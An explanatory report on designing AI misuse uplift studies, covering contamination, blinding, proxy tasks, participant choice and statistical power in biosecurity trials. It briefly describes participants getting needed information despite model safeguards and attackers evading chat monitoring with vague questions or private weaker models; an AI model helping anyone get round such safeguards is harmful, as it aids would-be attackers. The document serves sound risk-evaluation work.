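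Some researchers deliberately let the available models change during a trial. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, because a real attacker could switch to a new model too. They report that only 11% of participants used it and that it had no significant effect on the results. They also assigned participants on the shorter tasks to whichever benchmark had the fewest completed attempts, so no benchmark was attempted mostly before or mostly after a model change. Hong and colleagues added two new models in the last weeks of their trial. Neither trial can show how much uplift any particular model gave, since participants had several to choose from.

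Alternatively, developers could guarantee researchers access to an unchanged copy of the model for the length of a study, and label every version so that researchers notice any change. This depends on the cooperation of the company whose product is being tested. The model may also be out of date by the time people read the results.

### Control participants who use AI

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. A control participant with internet access may be able to open a chatbot easily. Researchers call it contamination when people in the control group use the treatment.

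Contamination usually makes the effect look smaller, and it distorts the ratio, U, more than the difference. In the invented laboratory task, 5% of the control group and 40% of the assisted group succeed. If a fifth of the control group secretly use a chatbot and benefit as much as the assisted group, the control group's success rate rises to 12%. The difference falls from 35 points to 28, and U falls from 8 to 3.3. Dividing the 28 points by 0.8, the difference between the groups' rates of chatbot use, recovers the true 35. Researchers can only make this correction if they know how many people in the control group used a chatbot.

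Practitioners described several defences to Paskov and colleagues:

- monitoring the control group and removing anyone who breaks the rules;
- providing restricted laptops or blocking websites on the network;
- keeping the groups apart, in different places or at different times;
- offering an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without penalty.

Monitoring control participants and blocking their access to AI cost money and make the setting less natural. Removing controls who use a chatbot anyway can bias the result, because they may be the ones doing worst, and the remaining group would then be stronger than a typical one. An amnesty works only if participants report their AI use honestly. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI despite the blocks, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

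How participants are paid also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues recorded every request on their own platform but couldn't rule out that participants used AI elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for doing well. But people who gain nothing by doing well may not try as hard as real attackers. Rewarding success makes participants more like attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

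AI can affect people in the control group who never use it, which researchers call spillover. For example, an assisted participant might share a chatbot's advice with a friend in the control group. Spillover can also happen within one person if they alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. This design needs fewer participants and cancels out differences in ability between them, but anything they learn from a chatbot on one task could help them on a later task without it.

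### Participants who know which group they are in

Patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but there is no convincing placebo for a conversation with a chatbot. Participants know whether they have the AI, and their expectations may change how they work, which is called an expectancy effect. Control participants who feel they have missed out may give up early, which inflates the apparent uplift. Others may work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which reduces it.

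Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, control participants came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped them, while participants with AI access came to think it was helping less. Both groups still reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. This is some evidence that the controls hadn't become discouraged, though people may not report their own effort accurately.

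Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing which participants had AI. In the Active Site trial, staff assessed physical samples from both groups mixed together, and they couldn't tell from a dish of cells whether a participant had used a chatbot. Written answers are harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that assisted participants wrote about 38 more words per answer and used more step-by-step lists. A grader who recognises this style could guess the group even if the answers are anonymous and shuffled.

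A trial could come closer to a true placebo by giving the control group an older or weaker chatbot and not telling anyone which version they have. But it would then measure the gain over that chatbot instead of the gain over having no AI.

Whether participants' expectations about the AI should count as part of the uplift depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who want to isolate a model's technical contribution have to treat these expectations as a source of error. If the aim is to estimate risk, their effect may belong in the result, because a novice who keeps going because he believes the AI will help him succeed is more dangerous than one who gives up.

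## Choosing tasks and participants that stand in for a real threat

Even a fair comparison measures uplift only for the task tested and for people like the participants. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and can't recruit terrorists, so the task and the participants are both substitutes. Poor substitutes can make an AI look harmless when it isn't, or dangerous even though a real attacker would still fail for other reasons.

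### Turning a threat model into a task

Researchers can break a threat model into a sequence of steps, such as getting materials, making something harmful and using it. They can then pick the steps where AI might help and look for safe tasks that need the same skills.

For the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues started from the laboratory work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, and imagined a novice attacker with nobody to ask for help. They gave participants five harmless tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), and measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. To match the lone attacker's situation, the researchers blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants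 read online forums but not post on them.

Hong and colleagues left out the steps of buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA work. They warn that their results don't show whether participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, drew up criteria for choosing tasks after a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure with harmless bacteria, half of them with ChatGPT. In order of importance, the researchers say a task should be:

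1. safe, even if participants make any likely mistake;
2. "resolving", meaning that almost nobody in the control group can complete it;
3. representative of something the attacker in the threat model would do;
4. segmented, so that people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before;
5. objective, so that success depends on measurements more than on an observer's opinion.

A representative task also needs representative equipment. While preparing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The measured uplift may therefore depend on which machines a study uses.

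The second and third criteria can conflict. If a step in a real attack is easy without AI, a representative task will be easy too, and low uplift will be the correct result. The Los Alamos team found its own task too easy for the control group, but staff had also helped volunteers who got stuck. The team suggests adding obstacles, such as time limits or mislabelled samples, that people would struggle to diagnose without AI. These would make uplift easier to detect, but partly by building it into the task. They are reasonable only if the attacker in the threat model would face them too.

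The threat model also determines what counts as success. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that, for a lone attacker who wants to cause a public disturbance, researchers might record only whether participants finish with poor materials. If the attacker would need a certain quantity of a toxin, researchers would measure how much of a harmless substitute participants produce.

### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

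Many uplift studies ask participants only for a written plan or a set of answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues call a gain on such tasks knowledge-based uplift, and reserve "real uplift" for a gain in what an untrained person can do in a laboratory.

Someone who can describe a procedure may still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. A beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until smooth and still not know how smooth dough feels. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera counts muscle memory and sense memory, which scientists acquire through hands-on mentorship, as part of this know-how. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, adds the small decisions and repairs that scientists leave out when they write up their methods.

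Tacit knowledge can become less of a barrier over time. Revill and Jefferson (2023) call it a slippery and poorly understood concept, and argue that information technology has already eroded parts of the barrier. The Active Site trial provides some support for this. More than half of the control group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for novices because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what text can't.

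Written and practical tasks can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on problems at a computer, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing laboratory work. The need for practical skill probably explains part of the gap, but the two trials also differed in their participants, their tasks and whether the AI's safeguards were on.

The distinction matters less for harms that consist of text or code. A participant who has written a convincing scam message has done much of a fraudster's work, though a fraudster also has to find victims and collect the money.

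### From single steps to a whole attack

After seeing their results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. That sounds modest, but an attack has many steps. Suppose there are five, AI multiplies the chance of passing each by 1.4, and passing one step has no bearing on passing the next. AI then multiplies the chance of completing all five by:

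1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

This is above the example threshold of 5 from Vaccaro and colleagues. However, the calculation depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

The steps probably aren't independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. Suppose half of people pass each of two steps without AI, and 70% pass each with it. If the steps are independent, 25% complete both without AI and 49% with it, nearly double. If the same people pass both steps, the rates are 50% and 70%, and the ratio stays at 1.4 however many steps there are. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences in individual skill, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. Cubing their ratio for a typical task, 1.42, would give 2.9. The 1.32 and 2.9 aren't strictly comparable, because 1.42 describes a hypothetical further task, but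 the gap is a reason not to multiply the ratios for individual steps automatically.

Ceilings cause another problem. If 80% of people pass a step without AI, a 1.4-fold gain would mean that 112% pass with it.

Errors in the estimated ratio also compound across steps. The estimate of 1.42 has a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the true ratio were 0.74 at every step, AI would cut the chance of completing all five to about a fifth of what it was; at 2.62, AI would raise it more than 120-fold. Even a large overall increase can leave the chance of success tiny. With a 10% chance at each of five independent steps, one person in 100,000 completes them all, and a 1.4-fold gain at every step raises this to about five in 100,000.

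A calculation based on tested steps also can't account for the steps researchers left out. If AI is especially good at finding suppliers, a trial that provides all the materials will understate its effect. Uplift at the later steps will matter much less if most attackers fail to set up a laboratory and AI can't help them do it.

Results for later steps may be misleading too. Participants in the Active Site trial had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but the people who reach a later step may differ between groups. If AI helps weaker participants through the first step, the assisted group will include more of them at the next one, and AI will seem less useful there than it is. In a segmented task, researchers avoid this by giving everyone a working product from the previous step. But then they can't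 observe mistakes that carry over, such as a contaminated sample that spoils the later steps.

The number of attempts participants get also affects the measured uplift. In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five control participants and three of five assisted participants completed all the stages on their first attempt. After a second attempt, with brief guidance from an expert, the totals rose to three control participants and four assisted participants, and the uplift ratio fell from 3 to 1.3. With ten participants this could easily be luck, but it illustrates how AI can seem less important when people have time to learn from failure. Researchers should therefore allow about as many attempts as the attacker they are studying would be willing to make.

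Finally, an attacker can choose among several routes. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the possible routes to study anything, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Suppose three routes each offer a 1% chance of success, and AI raises only the third, to 10%. A study of the first two would find no uplift, but an attacker could take the third, perhaps on the AI's advice. Some interviewees want organisations to pool their tasks in shared libraries, to cover more routes without each organisation paying for every task.

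### Predicting a dangerous task from a safe one

Another interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether the test environment resembled a real network: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Researchers usually defend a proxy by explaining why it resembles the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the resemblance. In their example, each task gets a rating on 18 features:

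- four about thinking: complexity, expertise, type of reasoning and time horizon;
- six about knowledge: programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering and materials;
- four about resources: tools, breadth of information, coordination and materials;
- four about risk: how detectable, reversible and immediate the harm is, and how large it could become.

They combine the ratings into a similarity index, S:

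S = Σwᵢpᵢtᵢ / (Σwᵢpᵢ × Σwᵢtᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the proxy's rating on feature i, tᵢ is the target's rating, and wᵢ is a weight for how much that feature matters. The symbol Σ means adding up over all 18 features. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, then converts similarity into a probability:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

A proxy is valid if uplift on it correlates with uplift on the target at 0.25 or more. In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They report that S is 0.78 and assume, for illustration, that β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59. These values give a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid, but this is not evidence that the proxy works because the coefficients are only illustrative.

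The index itself also has a mathematical flaw. The paper refers to a set of biosecurity weights but doesn't list them, so readers can't reproduce the 0.78. Applying the formula to the published ratings with equal weights gives very different answers depending on the size of the weights:

| Weights | S | P(valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted biosecurity weights | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Equal, adding up to 1 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
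| Equal, 1 for each feature | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The two sets of equal weights should give the same similarity, since both treat the features identically. They give different values because the weights appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling every weight halves S. The index also has no fixed value for a perfect match. With equal weights adding up to 1, comparing the proxy with itself gives 1.22, and comparing the target with itself gives 1.18. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, would fix both problems. It always gives 1 for a perfect match, and with equal weights it gives 0.90 for this pair.

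The assumed coefficients barely separate good proxies from bad ones. Two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair. The standard for validity is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target. The main text uses a stricter standard, which requires the proxy to account for more than 25% of the variation in new data, equivalent to a correlation above about 0.5.

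The main difficulty is that validating a proxy requires measuring uplift on the target, and nobody can run that experiment when the target is truly dangerous. Better formulas wouldn't solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with pairs of similar safe tasks and extending the findings to less similar ones. This could show which features matter among safe tasks, but researchers would still have to assume that the same pattern holds for dangerous ones. The choice of features also needs improvement, because none of the 18 directly records whether people must work with their hands, which may be one of the most important differences between a proxy and an attack.

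Vaccaro and colleagues present the index as an example for others to refine, and it hasn't been empirically validated yet. A suggestion from someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed is more practical for now. Before a study starts, researchers would ask experts and decision-makers how good the proxy is, and record what they think each possible result would imply. This can't prove that a proxy is valid, but it makes it harder for people to dismiss the proxy only after seeing a result they dislike.

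### People in place of attackers

Uplift studies use students and professionals as participants because real attackers won't take part. Sometimes even the right professionals are too expensive, which is why one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used law students instead of practising lawyers in a study of legal work.

Studies use the word "novice" for people with quite different backgrounds. The Los Alamos volunteers worked at a national laboratory but had never done laboratory biology. In the Active Site trial, participants could have up to two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy for the written tasks, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background and programming experience for the longer computer tasks. Some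 of their participants were new to biology but had evaluated language models before.

Volunteers also have different motives from attackers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and didn't let them study the tasks outside the sessions. Someone planning an attack could work every night for a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment meant to imitate an attacker's motivation might attract people who care mainly about the money. Ethics also limit how much researchers can pay, because a very large reward could pressure people into taking part.

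Fear of getting caught is harder to imitate. Volunteers have no reason to hide what they are doing, while an attacker who suspects a company monitors its chats might ask vaguer questions or use a weaker model on a private computer. This difference can make a study overstate uplift, even if its participants are less determined than an attacker.

Whether participants work alone should depend on the threat model. Romero-Severson and colleagues had their volunteers work separately because they were considering a lone attacker, but they note that a study of organised groups would need to let people work together. In a team, one member who is good with AI could help all the others. But teammates can also fill gaps in each other's knowledge, leaving less for the AI to add.

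### Skill with AI and safeguards

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. A trial of today's users can therefore underestimate what a model will make possible later. Another interviewee wanted researchers to distinguish how well people use a model now from how well they might use it a few years after its release, and the later ability is often what matters for safety.

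Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI, then recruit only skilled users or balance the groups by skill. Alternatively, they can train everyone. Hong and colleagues' four-hour course covered writing prompts, using image tools and dealing with false answers, but avoided examples from the study. Even so, 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the AI assess their cells or equipment. More specific training would probably bring participants closer to what a practised user can do, but it could also teach them part of the task.

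Skill with AI may matter less as models improve, because beginners don't need to write good prompts if the model can work out what they need. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the Active Site participants' chats and found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did.

Whether a model will help with dangerous requests is also part of the threat model. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that detect such requests. Switching these off doesn't necessarily remove all safeguards, because developers also train models to refuse. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

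Safeguards are difficult to test with a harmless proxy because filters that block requests about dangerous material may not block questions about a harmless substitute. A study could then find high uplift with the safeguards on, even if they would have stopped the real attack. Researchers would have to test the safeguards separately with dangerous requests.

### Whether to study novices or experts

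People who study AI and biological weapons disagree about whose uplift matters most. The main argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack if they could. The expected number of such people would be 250 among 250 million adults and 0.1 among 100,000 specialists. If AI enabled 1% of the willing novices and half of the willing specialists to succeed, novices would account for nearly all the extra attacks.

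That conclusion depends on novices having a realistic chance of success. If AI enabled only one willing novice in 100,000, the expected number of extra attacks would be 0.0025 by novices and 0.05 by specialists. The calculation also assumes that specialists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that people who want to attack don't seek training or recruit someone who has it. Some past attackers were trained. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training.

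Supporters of expert studies also argue that they can give early warning. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new capability well before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for novice uplift will act too late. But a model that is reliable only on textbook material could help novices a great deal without helping experts. Expert studies are most likely to give early warning when a model can solve specialised problems but still makes mistakes that a beginner would miss.

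Many people fall between novices and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Many of the Active Site "novices" may have been close to this group, since half came from biological fields. In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but their participants varied little in experience.

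Experts are harder to study than novices because their skill varies more. A recent graduate and a professor with twenty years of practice both count as experts, so a small trial could easily put more of the strongest people in one group. Having each expert work both with and without AI would avoid this, but it requires two equally difficult tasks. Half of the experts should start with AI so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

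Studies with novices are better for testing whether AI increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while studies with experts are better for testing whether it helps people who already have most of the skills. A reassuring result for one group therefore shouldn't reassure us about the other.

### Deciding what counts as success

Graders usually score written plans with a rubric, a list of criteria and the points each one earns. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed used different criteria, including viability, accuracy, completeness and innovation. A plan can score well on some of these and still be useless. If a rubric gives one point for each of ten steps, a plan with nine correct steps gets 90%, even if the mistake in the tenth would make the attack fail. To measure the threat, graders also need to identify fatal errors and record whether the plan as a whole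 would work.

Laboratory tasks allow more objective scoring, but researchers still have to decide where to set the threshold for success. Hong and colleagues gave each task a criterion for full success and a milestone for partial success. They lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the study had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

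To maintain this protection, called blinding, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two coordinators who had no part in scoring or analysis collected them. Zhang and colleagues withheld most of the correct answers from the researchers who ran the sessions so that they couldn't give hints. The team used language models to classify participants' written responses, without giving the models information about which group each response came from.

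Milestones are useful when few people finish a task. Those in the Active Site trial came fairly late in each task, so they couldn't distinguish someone who had made a good start from someone who had done nothing. Hong and colleagues therefore also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the assisted group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people have to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the beginning of a task can produce leads at several later steps.

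Scoring a step wrongly can also change the explanation for a result. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 assisted participants as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate for the practical work was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% under the original scoring. This makes it more likely that bad advice from the AI contributed to the low uplift, and means that a lack of practical skill explains less of it. The higher rate may overstate the whole group's practical skill, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the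 laboratory.

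## How many participants a study needs and what a null result means

Even with a fair comparison and a good proxy task, chance can hide uplift or create the appearance of it. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a laboratory task from 5% to 10%. In groups of 77, researchers would expect about four successes without AI and eight with it, and a few extra successes by chance in the control group could close that gap. A small study can easily find no clear difference even when the AI does help.

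### False alarms and misses

Researchers usually assume that AI makes no difference, then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 5%, they call the result statistically significant.

Significance tests can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a significant result when AI has no effect. A 5% threshold limits false alarms to about one in twenty studies where AI has no effect. A miss is a non-significant result when AI does have an effect. Power is the chance of avoiding a miss for an effect of a given size, so a study with 90% power to detect a doubling would miss a real doubling one time in ten.

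Researchers in many fields settle for 80% power with a 5% significance threshold, which means they accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues think misuse studies should have the opposite priority, because overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than worrying about a harmless one. They recommend at least 95% power with the same significance threshold. At 95% power the two error rates are equal, but their argument seems to call for misses to be rarer than false alarms.

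The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm burdens the developer with delays or unnecessary safeguards, while the public bears the harm from a miss. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has little commercial reason to add participants, since a small study will probably find no statistically significant effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early mistakes can set bad precedents in a young field and researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

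These positions conflict less than they seem to. A result with a p-value of 0.03 may be too weak to establish a scientific finding but strong enough to justify keeping a safeguard while someone runs a larger study. Both papers recommend reporting effect sizes and margins of uncertainty, which lets readers judge the evidence for their purposes.

A similar dispute arises when a study has several outcomes. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but it also makes real effects harder to detect, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues did not correct for their four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. The only significant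 difference in success rates was for growing cells, among participants who attended nearly every session. Its p-value of 2.5% would have been above the corrected threshold of 1.25%.

### How many people are enough

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group when the outcome is success or failure:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on the threshold for significance and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The value of z₂ depends on power and is 1.28 for 90% or 1.645 for 95%. For a rise from 5% to 10% with 90% power, the calculation is:

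n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 580

That is 1,160 people in total, more than seven times as many as in the Active Site trial. Detecting a fivefold rise, from 5% to 25%, takes only about 77 people per group, even with 95% power, because the gap is four times as wide and the number of people needed falls with the square of the gap.

| Success rate without AI | People per group to detect a doubling (90% power) | People per group to detect a fivefold rise (95% power) |
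|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 | 470 |
| 2% | 1,520 | 220 |
| 5% | 580 | 77 |
| 10% | 260 | 28 |

The approximation is rough when researchers expect only a few successes, and exact methods usually require somewhat more people. Dropouts also increase the number needed. If a sixth of each group dropped out and were counted as failures, detecting the doubling from 5% would take about 700 people per group.

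Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold rise as an example. At a 5% base rate, a study with 77 people per group would be large enough to detect a fivefold rise, but it would detect a doubling only about 22% of the time. This is acceptable only if a doubling wouldn't matter. If 1,000 people attempted an attack, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would mean 50 more successes.

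Loosening the threshold to accept false alarms 20% of the time would still give such a small study only about 46% power to detect the doubling. Tightening it to 0.5%, as Gipiškis and colleagues propose, would raise the number of people needed for 90% power from 580 to about 920 per group.

Low power also distorts positive results. With 77 people per group, a doubling from 5% to 10% would usually reach significance only if the observed gap were about 8 percentage points or more, rather than the true 5. Studies that detect the effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Gipiškis and colleagues cite evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals.

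Graded scores can carry more information than a count of successes because they distinguish a good attempt from a hopeless one even when both fail. Gipiškis and colleagues suggest planning to detect a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) when no better estimate is available. With their 0.5% significance threshold and 90% power, this takes roughly 210 to 370 people per group. They estimate that testing whether AI helps one kind of participant more than another takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

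### How the Active Site trial lost its power

Researchers have to guess the success rates before they can calculate a sample size, and a bad guess can make the sample size wrong. Hong and colleagues based their guesses on pilot simulations. For the control group, they assumed success rates of 53% at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. They also assumed a moderate correlation between success at growing cells and at producing the virus, since someone who can grow cells is more likely to get a virus out of them. These assumptions implied that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the assisted group would complete all three core tasks.

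Detecting that gap with 90% power took about 75 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and so requires fewer people. A two-sided test would have required about 89 per group.

In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) were more pessimistic. On average, they expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the assisted group to succeed. If they had been right, the trial would have had about 77% power.

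Only 6.6% of the control group completed the sequence. The planners had accurately estimated how many would succeed at growing cells (55% did), but only 18% completed the DNA task and 12% produced enough virus. Based on expert advice and pilot testing, the planners had expected novices to find the DNA and virus tasks much easier than they did.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with a base rate of 6.6%, they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). They had planned for an odds ratio of 2.9, so by this measure the loss of power looks moderate. But the planned effect was also a 2.15-fold rise in the success rate, which from 6.6% would reach only 14%, and the trial had about 46% power to detect that. Nobody knows which of these two ratios, if either, stays constant when a task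 turns out to be harder.

These figures may still be slightly optimistic because the team replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, which remains reliable when successes are rare but usually has less power. The team made this change before learning who had used AI.

A bigger pilot might have caught the problem. If the true success rate were 18.8%, a ten-person pilot would produce one success or none about 41% of the time, so such a result wouldn't have been very alarming. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or trials that give participants more time to finish.

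### When almost nobody succeeds

The Active Site trial had a floor effect, the loss of information when almost nobody in any group succeeds. Even if nobody in a group of 77 people succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%. If both groups had no successes, one group's true rate could be several times the other's and the results wouldn't show it.

This makes it hard for researchers to choose a task. The "resolving" tasks that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, which almost nobody can complete without AI, leave plenty of room for improvement. A low success rate in the control group isn't a problem if AI enables many more people to succeed. About 45 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 25% with 95% power. But researchers don't know beforehand whether AI will help that much, and if it doesn't, they learn very little. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore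 recommend checking for floor effects in a pilot.

Zhang and colleagues found clear uplift on biology problems done at a computer, although their control group's accuracy was similarly low, at about 5%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87. The increase in accuracy was large, and each participant could attempt several short problems and so supplied more than one result.

Asking each participant several questions gives a study more information, but less than the number of answers suggests, because answers from the same person tend to resemble one another. Suppose ten people in one group answer 20 questions each, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1. Their 200 answers give about as much information as 69 independent ones, since 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 69. Laboratory trials can't easily give each participant many tasks, because one task may take weeks.

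Recording partial progress also helps when few participants complete the whole task. If half of the control group had reached a milestone, the Active Site trial would have had about 68% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on it, compared with 36% for the full sequence. The trial's actual milestones came too late in the tasks to help much. In virus production, 13% of the control group reached the milestone and 12% completed the task.

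The 22 smaller steps were more informative, but to analyse them Hong and colleagues also had to assume that, within each task, AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. This looks doubtful for the DNA task, because the assisted group was ahead at every step until the last, where it fell behind. A single odds ratio doesn't distinguish help with starting from help with finishing. Finishing matters more for a threat assessment, although Hong and colleagues reasonably argue that someone who gets further may be more likely to succeed eventually.

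### Combining evidence from several tasks

Each task in the Active Site trial had too few successes to settle much alone, so Hong and colleagues also analysed all five together. They used Bayesian models, which start with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and update it with the data. In simplified form, their preferred model was:

log-odds of success = aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼ × AIᵢ

Here aⱼ is how easy task j is, sᵢ is the skill of person i, and bⱼ is the effect of AI on task j. AIᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for everyone else. The model assumes the five effects are related but not identical, so it pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for tasks with the least data. This is called partial pooling. If AI helps with four tasks, that counts as some evidence that it helps with the fifth.

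Pooling can change the result substantially. Four of 77 assisted participants completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 controls, a ratio of 0.79. The pooled model's estimate for the same sequence was higher, at 1.32, because the assisted group did better on four of the five individual tasks, two of which (measuring liquid and measuring genetic material) weren't part of the sequence.

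This is an improvement only if AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another. Hong and colleagues compared how well models with and without pooling predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. The scores were nearly identical (−309.0 and −310.8), so the data provide little evidence either way. With only five tasks, the prior probably also influences how strongly the model pulls the estimates together. The easier tasks supply most of the successes, so they may affect the estimate for a "typical" task more than the difficult ones that would stop a real attacker.

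The average effect was broadly similar in all four models the team tried, but the estimates for individual tasks differed, so the average is more trustworthy than the pooled estimate for any single task. Because Hong and colleagues added this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, it is better treated as a useful estimate than as a confirmatory test.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

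A non-significant result may mean that AI makes little difference, or that the study was too small to detect a large one. One of Anthropic's evaluations had eight people in each condition. If a study of that size counted successes and nobody in the control group succeeded, at least five of the eight assisted participants would have to succeed for the result to be significant in a two-sided exact test. The result would not be significant even if AI took half the group from failure to success.

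Gipiškis and colleagues warn against reading a null result as no effect without considering the study's power and precision. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The Active Site trial compared how often people completed the core sequence with and without AI, and the 95% interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a fivefold rise is well outside the interval.

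Researchers can use an equivalence test to check directly whether an effect is small. They first choose the largest effect they would regard as unimportant, then try to rule out anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which uses one test to rule out effects above an upper limit and another to rule out effects below a lower limit. At the 5% level, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. When the only concern is that AI makes people more dangerous, the upper test is enough.

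A small sample makes an ordinary significance test more likely to find no significant difference, which is the reassuring result. An equivalence test gives the reassuring result only if the confidence interval fits between preset limits, and a small study's interval is usually too wide to fit. A developer that had to pass an equivalence test before claiming safety would therefore have a reason to recruit more participants.

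The Active Site result would support a claim that AI made no important difference to completing the sequence if the upper limit were 5, but not if it were 2. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to look for an improvement, not to show equivalence, and anyone who picks a limit now can choose it to get the conclusion they want. So researchers need to set the limit before seeing the data, preferably with the people who will use the result.

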